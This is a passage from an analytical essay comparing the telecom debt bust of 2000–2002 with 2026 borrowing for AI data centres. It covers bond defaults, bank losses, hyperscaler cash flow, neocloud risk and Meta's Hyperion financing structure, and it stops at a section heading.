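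By 2002 only 2% to 5% of the fibre in the United States was carrying traffic, according to *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future* (Gabriel, 2002). Gabriel, an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned against reading this as proof of a glut. Laying the cable was only about 5% of the cost of bringing it into service, so it made sense to put extra cable in a trench while it was open and buy the expensive equipment to "light" it only when customers appeared. Gabriel thought a shortage of working capacity might soon follow.

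Even so, he acknowledged that falling prices for network capacity pointed to too much supply. Competition had also pushed the price of long-distance calls to new lows. Telecom service companies' profits fell by about 80% in 2001, after their debts had grown rapidly for several years. In Minsky's terms, falling income was turning hedge borrowers into speculative and Ponzi ones.

The damage spread quickly to suppliers. Monthly orders for communications equipment fell from $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001, and the equipment makers cut about 60,000 jobs in 2001, a fifth of their workforce. Their factories ran at 87% of capacity in May 2000, a month before orders peaked, and at about 55% by the time Gabriel wrote.

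### What bondholders and banks lost

Owners of telecom bonds lost heavily. In *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, Altman and Bana (2003) counted a record $96.9 billion of defaults in 2002 among American and Canadian high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade. That was 12.8% of the market, and telecom and other communications companies accounted for more than half of the defaulted debt. Investors recovered only 16.6 cents on the dollar from communications companies, compared with about 25 cents for all defaults. These figures imply a loss of roughly $42 billion on telecom bonds that year. In Europe, where the market was smaller, about 40% of high-yield bonds defaulted, nearly all of them from telecom companies.

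WorldCom, a large long-distance carrier, was the biggest case. Its bonds were once rated A-, comfortably investment grade. They lost investment-grade status in May 2002, and within two months the company defaulted on about $30 billion of bonds. WorldCom had faked its earnings, but Altman and Bana believed that it went bankrupt because it lost its credibility and could no longer refinance. Investors who had bought the bonds a few months earlier at $40 for each $100 of face value recovered $12 to $14.

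Thirteen of the companies that defaulted in 2002, including WorldCom, had been investment grade when they issued their bonds, and they accounted for 44% of the defaulted debt. An investment-grade rating therefore gives limited assurance to someone who lends for ten years to a company in a fast-changing industry.

Banks lost much less. The best record of their position is *Bank Regulatory Agencies Find Adversely Rated Syndicated Loans Continue to Increase* (2002), which reports the results of an annual review by the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC. The review covers loans and loan commitments of at least $20 million shared by three or more institutions. "Classified" loans have serious weaknesses, and the "loss" column shows the part that the regulators put in their worst category.

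| Lender | Telecom and cable lending | Classified | Loss | Loss as share of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | $45.0 billion | $10.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 4.0% |
| Foreign banks | $60.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $3.2 billion | 5.3% |
| Nonbanks | $29.4 billion | $10.5 billion | $2.6 billion | 8.8% |
| Total | $134.4 billion | $36.3 billion | $7.6 billion | 5.7% |

Regulators classified 3.9% of telecom lending as troubled in 2001 and 27% in 2002. Loans that looked sound in one review were in trouble by the next, so a low rate of late payment is weak evidence that loans made during a boom are safe.

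The table probably understates the banks' eventual losses, because regulators did the work in the second quarter of 2002, before WorldCom went bankrupt in July. It also doesn't account for any insurance that lenders had bought against default. Nonbanks had bought some troubled loans at a discount, so their losses may have been smaller than the table shows. Even with these caveats, bondholders lost far more than American banks did.

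### Why the banking system survived

Greenspan said in November 2002 that no major American financial institution had defaulted, although investors had lost $8 trillion in the stock market. He said this was mainly because banks had more capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) than in earlier decades and had spread their risk. They shared large loans with one another, sold some of them, and used credit derivatives, contracts in which another party agrees to cover the loss if a borrower defaults. Much of the risk moved to insurers and pension funds, which could take a loss without facing a run because most of what they owe is due far in the future.

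In *Why Were Banks Better Off in the 2001 Recession?*, a 2004 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Schuermann agreed that banks had become better at managing risk. In 2001, banks and securities firms together passed on about $350 billion of credit risk through derivatives. Banks also entered the recession with some of their highest profits in 30 years. But Schuermann thought they were partly lucky, because the recession was mild and short-term interest rates fell fast. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for longer ones, so a fall in short-term rates cuts their costs before it cuts their income.

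That luck matters for Dalio's warning because he expects interest rates to rise. If banks faced losses on AI loans while their own borrowing costs were rising, they would have less profit to absorb those losses than banks had in 2001. The telecom bust therefore provides little evidence of how banks would cope with the combination of loan losses and rising rates that Dalio fears.

### Dot-com shares and mortgages

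Dot-com companies raised most of their money by selling shares. When they failed, shareholders lost their savings, but the companies usually had little debt to default on. The dot-com and telecom booms overlapped, and the Los Angeles Times' *Corporate Debt Drags on Economy* observed in February 2002 that enthusiasm for telecom debt had rivalled that for dot-com shares. Non-financial companies then owed more than $4.9 trillion, about $1 trillion more than in 1998, and some analysts expected those debts to hold back the recovery. The recession that followed the share bubble and the business debt boom was mild.

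The 2008 crisis began with household debt. *Zombies at Large?* cites research that attributes much of the recession's depth, and the slow recovery, to overstretched households. Families with large mortgages cut their spending when house prices fell, which hurt businesses outside housing. Banks had also kept much mortgage risk, directly or through complex securities, and funded much of it with short-term borrowing that lenders could quickly withdraw.

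Some of the financial practices Greenspan praised in his 2002 speech helped keep the telecom bust mild but contributed to the next debt bust. He credited collateralised debt obligations, which pool many loans and sell claims on them to investors, with helping to spread telecom losses. Six years later, obligations of the same type, filled with mortgage debt, caused enormous losses at large banks. He also praised the mortgage market for letting homeowners borrow against their houses and keep spending through the telecom bust.

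Greenspan warned that credit derivatives were too new to have gone through a widespread downturn. Risk that leaves the banks can come back to them if the new holders have borrowed from banks, or if they all try to sell at once. The risk to banks from AI debt they have passed to others therefore depends partly on the buyers' finances.

### How AI compares with telecoms

In both the telecom and AI booms, companies built ahead of demand for a technology that was real but whose revenue nobody could predict. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* lists debt and overcapacity as causes of the telecom bubble and says AI data centres may face a similar risk of being underused. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in May that AI investment as a share of GDP was on course to pass the peak of the late 1990s.

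Many of the telecom borrowers were new companies, and the wireless ones had rarely made a profit, whereas the largest AI spenders have very profitable older businesses. *How to spot an AI bubble*, published by the fund manager Capital Group, found that most of the big AI companies had low debt relative to earnings at the end of 2025. Alphabet and Nvidia had more cash than debt. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note that compares the two buildouts, also found that operating cash flow pays for most of the AI buildout. Quartz concluded that AI borrowing was not the same kind of borrowing as in telecoms, though it called the longer answer "more unsettling".

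This difference matters most to lenders, but it is shrinking. In May, analysts expected capital expenditure to take up 94% of the five largest hyperscalers' operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives. Quartz reports that Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, warned in December 2025 that heavy bond sales by AI companies were creating a debt problem the dot-com boom had not had. The difference is also smaller for smaller AI companies without a profitable older business, which look more like the telecom newcomers.

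Chips also age faster than cable. *The Capex Cycle* estimates that short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost of AI than it did of the fibre networks. If a chip is useful for five years and a cable for 25, sitting idle for two years uses up 40% of the chip's useful life but only 8% of the cable's. Unused fibre was still usable when demand eventually came, and whoever bought it cheaply out of bankruptcy could profit. Someone who bought five-year-old chips the same way might get very little.

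The contrast between long-lived fibre and short-lived chips is not that sharp, because the equipment that sent data through the fibre cost far more than the cable and also went out of date. A glut of chips would clear within a few years as they wore out or became obsolete, whereas spare fibre could hold down prices for much longer. Clearing the glut sooner would help the industry recover, but it would not help lenders who had taken the chips as collateral.

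How heavily capacity is currently used is a poor guide to how either the telecoms boom or the AI boom ends. At least 95% of the fibre in the telecoms network was dark, but it was mostly cheap spare cable, so it makes a weak contrast with busy data centres. The equipment factories, the more expensive part of the industry, were busy until just before their orders collapsed. Full data centres would show that customers want today's capacity at today's prices. Lenders also need to know whether customers will pay for the capacity now under construction. Prices are a better early sign of that, and in telecoms they were falling while companies were still building.

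### How much a few cases can prove

People remember the telecom boom because it ended in a crash. Investment booms that paid off attract less attention, so looking only at famous bubbles overstates how often large booms end badly. The statistical studies avoid some of this problem by covering whole countries over many decades, but they contain fewer separate events than their size suggests. For example, many countries had financial crises in 2008 that shared common causes, so counting each as an independent test makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

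These studies also can't prove that debt caused the damage. Lenders are usually most generous when they are most optimistic, so fast credit growth may partly result from the same optimism that makes companies overbuild. If so, limiting the debt would protect lenders but not prevent all of the waste.

Railway history shows the risk of relying on the telecom case alone. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written during the telecom bust, compared the fibre glut with the American railway boom after the Civil War. Both booms left useful networks but ruined many of the companies that built them. However, the railway booms ended in depressions in 1873 and 1893, while the telecom bust came with a mild recession. The United States had no central bank in the railway era, whereas in 2001 the Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates quickly. That may explain much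 of the difference, but the two economies differed in too many other ways to tell from two cases.

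## How much AI companies have borrowed and whether they can repay it

AI debt is now about as large in dollars as the sum that telecom companies borrowed worldwide from 1998 to 2001, though it is smaller relative to the economy because of inflation and growth since then. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve put outstanding public debt tied to "advanced computing" at more than $1.1 trillion in October. The largest borrowers can cover their interest several times over, partly with income from businesses they built before the AI boom. But several of them now spend more cash than they bring in, and companies with much weaker finances have also borrowed.

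### What each total counts

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX sold about $244 billion of bonds worldwide from January to mid-July 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. They sold $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024 (figures relayed in 许, *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*).

Brill wrote in his November article for Fortune that Amazon had sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026, Alphabet $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. About $71 billion of the $229 billion total was in foreign currencies.

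Brill's figures were probably out of date when Fortune published them on 30 November. He wrote that Microsoft was the only major hyperscaler that had not issued debt in 2026, but Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, used company filings to show that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet had raised $50 billion and another €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November. Brill's total is also almost identical to the $228.8 billion that the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities counted for the five big cloud companies up to 8 October, according to 金融界's AI-written summary of the broker's research, *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026). If Brill's figures stop at about the same date, the later debt sales bring the total to roughly $280 billion, plus €15 billion.

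Other counts cover many more borrowers. In June, the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast more than $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, according to Phoenix Herald's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. That forecast now looks low because the Fed's count had passed $680 billion by October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a separate market estimate of $599 billion.

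The table also includes figures compiled by the fund manager Vanguard and reported in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, and a count by S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

| Who counted, and where it appeared | Raised in 2026 | Up to | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | $132 billion | 31 July | Bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, probably in dollars only |
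| Wall Street Journal, in 许 | $244 billion | Mid-July | Bonds worldwide of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX |
| Brill | $229 billion | Probably October | Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in all currencies |
| Tianfeng, in 金融界 | $229 billion | 8 October | Bonds of the five big cloud companies |
| S&P, in Axios | $255 billion | Early June | Bonds and new shares of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
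| Morgan Stanley, in Phoenix Herald | $236 billion | 31 May | AI-related debt worldwide |
| Market estimate, in EconoTimes | $599 billion | November | AI-related debt |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | Over $680 billion | October | Debt tied to advanced computing, except some private deals |

The Journal's and Vanguard's totals probably differ because Vanguard left out bonds in foreign currencies. Nvidia and SpaceX each sold about $25 billion of bonds in the summer, and subtracting those from the Journal's count leaves about $194 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Two weeks later, Vanguard found only $132 billion, even with Microsoft on its list. Vanguard was measuring the companies' share of the American investment-grade market, and the $62 billion difference is close to Brill's figure of $71 billion for their foreign-currency bonds.

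Axios' figure is high for so early in the year because it includes share sales. Alphabet alone announced one of more than $80 billion in June. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much the companies owe.

The Fed's total is the largest, but it omits some private credit. According to EconoTimes, it includes public bonds and Rule 144A securities, which only large institutions can buy, but excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which borrowers arrange privately with a small number of lenders. The Fed acknowledges that this omission makes the true total hard to measure.

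All these counts also measure issuance, the amount raised during a period. A company that sells a $10 billion bond to repay an old one of the same size adds $10 billion to issuance but nothing to its debt. The Fed's $1.1 trillion is a better guide to what borrowers owe. Tianfeng's figure for outstanding debt is almost three times as large, at $3.21 trillion, because it covers companies throughout the global AI supply chain. It probably includes a lot of borrowing that has little to do with AI.

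AI borrowers' share of the bond market also depends on which companies are counted. In Vanguard's data, five hyperscalers accounted for 11% of American investment-grade bond sales in the first seven months of 2026, up from 2% in 2024. The Fed puts the AI share at about 31%, but it includes more borrowers and leaves banks and other financial companies out of the total. Those companies sell many of the bonds in the wider market, so excluding them makes the AI share larger.

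### Spending has overtaken cash flow

E15 wrote of more than $400 billion of AI investment in 2026, about half of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone are likely to spend. Its figure is roughly right for 2025, when the five companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) was $416 billion, according to Chief Investment Officer. By the end of July, analysts expected $777 billion for 2026 and $1.08 trillion for 2027. In September, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, put the 2026 figure above $800 billion.

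Lower forecasts for 2026 mostly cover slightly different periods or companies. FactSet (2026) expected the five companies to spend more than $690 billion, but it used their fiscal years, and Microsoft's and Oracle's end around the middle of the calendar year. Morgan Stanley's $700 billion forecast leaves out Oracle.

The research group Epoch AI found that the five companies' infrastructure spending was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

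Moltzen found that Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash in the quarter that ended in September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) was therefore about minus $35 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' combined full-year capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

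Companies become more sensitive to interest rates when their free cash flow is negative. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) explains this with a standard idea in corporate finance, that companies use their own money before they turn to lenders and investors. Higher bond yields barely affected hyperscalers when they could pay for data centres from cash flow, but can lead them to build less now that they need outside money. This makes Dalio's argument stronger than it would have been two years ago.

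A company with negative free cash flow may still be able to pay its debts. Amazon could have brought its free cash flow up to zero that quarter by cutting capital expenditure by 45%, and it would still have invested more than $42 billion. A company that borrows to expand is in a different position from one that borrows to cover its running costs, even if both overspend by the same amount.

The comparison has limits, because Amazon may have signed contracts for equipment and buildings that it can't cancel cheaply. But the largest companies, unlike the telecom newcomers of 2001, could stop building and still have a profitable business.

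Debt also pays for only part of the spending. Brill's $229 billion of bonds would cover about 29% of $800 billion in capital expenditure, and the November sales raise that to more than a third. The share was smaller before 2026. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied ten large technology companies. Those building data centres invested an average of $196 billion a quarter between late 2024 and mid-2026, and their net borrowing (new debt minus repayments) averaged $30 billion, or about 15% of that investment, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

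### Brill's case that the hyperscalers can carry the debt

Brill argues that the rise in hyperscalers' debt is less alarming when compared with the rise in their earnings. Between the end of 2024 and November 2026, their debt grew by $365 billion and their EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) grew by $323 billion, increases he calls nearly matched. His firm, Invesco, may hold bonds issued by these companies, which would give him a reason to want other investors to stay confident.

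The two numbers are not directly comparable, because debt is the total owed on a given date, while EBITDA is earned every year. Their similar size means that one more year of the higher earnings would nearly cover the additional borrowing, if the companies spent those earnings on nothing else. It does not mean that earnings have already paid for the debt.

Read that way, the comparison favours Brill, because the new debt is only about 1.1 times the new yearly earnings, a light burden by the usual standards of corporate lending. But the companies spend the money on something else, mainly more data centres.

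EBITDA also makes businesses whose equipment wears out quickly look more profitable than they are, because it ignores depreciation, the yearly cost of using up an asset. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus is computing equipment. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6% to buy chips that last five years, and the chips earn $25 billion a year after running costs. A lender looking only at EBITDA would see an extra $25 billion of earnings, more than four times the $6 billion in yearly interest. But the chips also lose $20 billion of value each year, so the company loses $1 billion a year on the investment.

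Brill expects hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to become positive again by 2029. If so, borrowing needs could start to decline in 2028. According to Channelwise, S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow to be negative at all six hyperscalers it follows in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

A gap of $200 billion is manageable for companies that sold $229 billion of bonds in roughly the first ten months of this year, but Brill's forecast may be too low. Amazon's and Alphabet's third-quarter shortfalls totaled $44 billion, or about $176 billion if they continued for a year. Analysts expect the five largest hyperscalers to raise capital expenditure by another $300 billion in 2027. The third quarter may have been unusual, and Brill may expect much stronger cash flow from other companies. Still, his forecast leaves little room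 for Amazon's or Alphabet's shortfall to grow.

The recovery depends on earnings growing very fast. Brill cites a projection that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, reaching 2.2 times its 2026 level. If it grew 20% a year, it would reach only 1.7 times that level, about a fifth less than projected.

Spending also has to level off. The analysts' forecasts that Chief Investment Officer published show it leveling off almost at once, at $1.19 trillion in 2028, $1.15 trillion in 2029 and $1.17 trillion in 2030. If the companies spent a tenth more than expected in 2029, they would need another $115 billion.

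Recent forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong. In December 2025, Bank of America expected hyperscalers' capital expenditure to reach $632 billion by 2029, as Fortune (2025) reported. By July 2026, analysts expected the five largest to pass that figure that year. The bank also expected only Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029, but S&P now expects a free cash flow shortfall at every hyperscaler it covers. Forecasters may be right that spending will flatten in 2028, but they have repeatedly underestimated how much these companies are willing to build.

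Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and that the American buildout will require $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of almost $1.3 trillion a year. Hyperscalers would pay for only part of this, and others would have to fund the rest.

### Whether they can pay the interest

Lenders often look at interest cover, the number of times a company's earnings could pay its interest bill. A rough upper limit on that bill shows how easily the largest companies could pay it. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the seven largest AI firms would probably have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year, Lichtenberg reports. Barr was referring to Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

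Oracle agreed to pay 8.65% interest on bonds it sold in the autumn that come due in 2046. If all seven companies paid that rate on all $800 billion, their interest would be about $69 billion a year. Bank of America's December forecast implied that hyperscalers were then generating about $560 billion a year in operating cash flow, which is about eight times that exaggerated interest bill, without counting any cash from Nvidia or Broadcom.

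The actual interest bill is much smaller because the companies sold many of their bonds when rates were lower. Most of the bonds that hyperscalers issued in 2025 run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), an analysis from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Little of the existing debt comes due soon. Moltzen lists 2027 repayments of $15.25 billion by Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet, on bonds that pay between 0.8% and 4.55%. Replacing all of them at Oracle's 8.65% would cost about $1.3 billion a year in interest, an amount Amazon's operations bring in in about three days. Refinancing will therefore not turn these companies as a group into what Minsky called speculative or Ponzi borrowers next year. Their exposure to higher rates comes almost entirely from what they still plan to borrow.

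The St. Louis Fed economists also found that debt at their ten companies fell from nearly 30% of assets in 2023 to roughly 25% in early 2026, because assets grew faster than debt. The share stayed near 34% at other listed American companies.

This measure is less reassuring if the assets are chips that may lose value faster than the companies assume in their accounts. A company with $25 of debt and $100 of assets would see its ratio rise to 31% if $20 of those assets turned out to be worthless. The ten companies also included Apple and IBM, which are not among the five big builders, and three chip companies that have repaid more debt than they borrowed. The average therefore makes the heaviest builders look safer than they are. The ratio also leaves out future lease payments and purchase commitments, which for some companies are larger than their debt.

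### Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds

Lenders charge some AI companies more than others. On bonds that come due in 2046, Microsoft pays 6.15%, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%, according to Moltzen. At those rates, Oracle would pay $250 million more a year than Microsoft on $10 billion of borrowing.

Oracle's cash shortfall does not explain the difference. Moltzen puts Oracle's operating cash flow at $23.1 billion and its capital expenditure at $28.5 billion, but does not give the period. Oracle's capital expenditure was therefore 23% higher than its operating cash flow, compared with 82% higher at Amazon, so Amazon looks like the riskier borrower on this measure alone.

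Amazon has far more to fall back on than Oracle, because it could cut its data-centre spending and still have a huge retail business and an established cloud business. Fortune reported that Oracle lacked its rivals' ability to generate cash and had little capacity for more debt. Oracle's lease obligations were also rising fast. It can manage the $5 billion of bonds it has to repay in 2027, but it needs lenders to keep financing its expansion until the new data centres earn enough.

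SpaceX sold its first bonds in June. Investors had no earlier prices to guide them, and the price of its ten-year bonds soon fell, 许 reports. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, so its lenders are exposed to both rockets and AI. In October it signed up for about $40 billion more in financing for Nvidia chips. The riskiest part could cost as much as 8.75%, compared with 6.65% on its most expensive bonds from June, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). The two kinds of debt have different terms, so the gap doesn't measure how much SpaceX's own credit has deteriorated.

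Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, are in a more precarious position. They have no older business large enough to cover the debt payments if customers leave or rental prices fall. Ehsan reports that in mid-October, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied about a 64% chance of default within five years. Such estimates usually overstate the danger because sellers charge extra for taking on risk, and CoreWeave had not missed a payment. Still, comparable figures for Microsoft and Alphabet are far lower.

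A modest fall in rental prices can leave a neocloud unable to cover its debt payments. Suppose it takes in $100 million a year in rent, spends $40 million on power and staff, and owes $50 million in interest and repayments, leaving $10 million. If rents fall 15% when contracts come up for renewal, its revenue drops to $85 million and it is $5 million short, even if its data centres are full. Long fixed-price contracts protect it from this, provided the customers can pay.

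### OpenAI and the customers behind the debt

OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity from other companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, under multi-year contracts. Those companies can show the contracts to lenders as evidence of future income. Lenders to a data centre may therefore depend on OpenAI's payments without having lent it any money.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). That means it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. In early December, Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

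Even at $50 billion a year, OpenAI's revenue equals about 6% of the capital expenditure that analysts expect from the five largest hyperscalers in 2026. OpenAI could not support the buildout alone, so hyperscalers also need income from other AI developers, businesses that use their clouds, and AI in their own products.

Interest cover, the ratio of operating profit to interest payments, means little for a company like OpenAI, which has no operating profit. OpenAI pays part of its bills with money from investors. Its suppliers look like Minsky's hedge borrowers, which can pay both interest and principal from their cash flow, only as long as investors keep funding OpenAI.

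If OpenAI can't pay for its data centres, who bears the loss depends on which company borrowed to build them. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that leading AI developers rely on hyperscalers' balance sheets and creditworthiness to get access to data centres. If Microsoft borrows to build a data centre and OpenAI stops paying, Microsoft still owes its bondholders and can pay them from its other businesses. A neocloud that also depends on OpenAI may have no other way to repay its lenders. Oracle is somewhere between the two.

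If OpenAI failed while demand for AI stayed strong, a competitor could take over its data centre space, perhaps within months. Lenders would lose most if OpenAI failed because demand for AI across the industry was lower than expected, since there would then be few other tenants.

### Selling shares instead

Companies can also finance data centres by selling shares, as Alphabet did in June. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Alphabet enlarged its offering to $84.75 billion. Borrowing that much at 7% interest would have cost Alphabet almost $6 billion a year. Selling shares avoided that interest but left existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

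Ehsan reports that Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock, including $12.5 billion of preferred shares that automatically convert to ordinary shares in August 2029. Preferred shares usually pay a fixed dividend, so they cost the company cash until they convert, much as a loan would, but Meta will not have to repay the $12.5 billion.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so it had sold only about 5% of its shares. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

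If Meta sells all the shares it plans to, the three companies will have raised about $260 billion from share sales, which is comparable to the five big hyperscalers' bond sales in 2026. The buildout therefore depends less on debt than it would appear from the bond figures alone, at least for companies whose shares investors want.

Hyperscalers could also repay debt with money they currently give to shareholders. In the St. Louis Fed study, companies building data centres paid shareholders 13.6% of their operating cash flow, half the share of an earlier period. That was still about $27 billion a quarter, almost as much as their net borrowing. A company can suspend dividends and buybacks without defaulting, though its share price would probably fall.

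Share sales did little to calm the bond market. According to 许, investors took Alphabet's offering as a sign that it might spend even more on AI, not that it would borrow less. If a company uses the money from new shares to expand its plans, its lenders gain some protection because shareholders absorb losses first, but it may still borrow just as much.

Selling shares is also cheapest when prices are high. At half the valuation, Anthropic would have had to sell about twice as large a stake to raise the same sum. Telecom companies could no longer sell shares just when they needed to. Alphabet and Meta could survive without new share sales by building less. Companies that lose money have fewer options, so a fall in AI share prices could leave them seeking loans when lenders are least willing to make them.

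## Borrowing through separate companies, leases and chip-backed loans

Brill points out that technology companies also raise significant sums outside their own bond sales. Much of this money comes through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that each own one project and borrow against it. The technology company leases the project from the vehicle, which shows lenders the lease as proof of future income. If the project fails, lenders can take what the vehicle owns, but they can claim from the technology company only what it promised in the lease and any guarantee.

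### Who owns Hyperion and who lends to it

Hyperion is a data centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, to develop and own it. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta 20%, and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, according to Meta (2025). Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and received about $3 billion from the venture.

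The $27 billion pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not for chips, so Hyperion's lenders have no direct stake in how fast chips lose value. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a finished campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, one of Hyperion's size, just over two gigawatts, would cost about $85 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

Most of the money came from $27.3 billion of bonds sold by Beignet Investor LLC, a vehicle on Blue Owl's side of the deal. *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, by the rating agency S&P Global Ratings, explains the bonds' A+ rating. The fund manager PIMCO was the lender Meta named when it announced the deal. BlackRock, another fund manager, bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, Fortune (2025) reported.

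Beignet's bonds pay a fixed 6.58% and mature in 2049. Meta's own bonds due in 2053 cost it 5.44%, according to *Study*, a blog post on the deal by the investor findvalue23. On $27.3 billion, the difference is initially about $311 million a year. Beignet's rating was only one step below Meta's, so the extra yield looked generous, and Beignet's bonds soon rose about 10% in price. Meta could probably have borrowed more cheaply even through this structure.

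Beignet also borrowed more than $21.6 billion, Blue Owl's 80% share of the development costs. Much of the excess probably covers interest during construction, which is about $1.8 billion a year. Meta's leases do not start until 2029, so until then Beignet is what Minsky called a Ponzi borrower, one whose income does not cover its interest.

### What Meta promised

Meta leased the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to stay for up to 20. Leases on data centres this size usually run at least ten years, according to Bisnow, a property news site. Meta wanted the short term because it does not know how much computing capacity it will need in the 2030s.

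Meta's accounts for March 2026 list rent of $12.31 billion for the four-year initial term, or about $3.1 billion a year. The rent is enough to service the debt but not to repay it by the end of that term. If Beignet repaid the $27.3 billion with interest in equal annual instalments over 20 years, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year and still owe roughly $24 billion when the initial term ended.

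Lenders probably wouldn't have accepted this without further protection, so Meta guaranteed the value of the campus for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew, and certain other conditions hold, it must pay the venture any shortfall between the property's value at the time and an agreed threshold. The thresholds total about $28 billion at first and decline over time, presumably as Beignet repays the debt. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

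Meta also took on much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, it covers cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget and must pay full rent even if the campus opens late, although it gets credits that it can recover gradually.

### What happens if Meta leaves early

Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, at the end of the initial term. Beignet still owes $24 billion, the guarantee threshold has dropped to $25 billion, and demand for data centres is so weak that the campus is worth only $15 billion. Meta pays the venture the $10 billion difference. The venture sells the campus for $15 billion and has $25 billion in all, enough to repay the lenders in full and leave $1 billion for the owners.

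The table varies these assumptions. For simplicity, it treats the lenders as having first claim on everything the venture receives.

| Situation in 2033 | Campus value | Meta pays | Lenders lose | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | $30 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $6 billion |
| Weak demand | $15 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Weak demand, threshold of only $20 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |
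| Weak demand, conditions for the guarantee not met | $15 billion | Nothing | $9 billion | Nothing |

In the ordinary bad case, Meta and Blue Owl's investors bear most of the loss, and bondholders are unharmed. The bondholders' risk depends on how fast the threshold falls compared with the debt, and on what conditions apply. Meta says its payment is based on the property's fair value when the company leaves, so a later sale at a lower price could leave another shortfall.

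Meta could easily afford the $10 billion, since it earned $26.8 billion in net profit in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But it would be most likely to abandon a data centre if AI disappointed, when other companies would also be giving up space. It would then owe the most on its guarantees while its own AI investments were losing value.

The guarantee also lasts only 16 years from 2029, so it ends in 2045, four years before the bonds mature. If Meta left after that, lenders would have to rely on the campus, with buildings designed for the computers of 2029, to recover whatever Beignet still owed. After 16 years of instalments, that might be about $8.5 billion.

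### Why the debt does not count as Meta's

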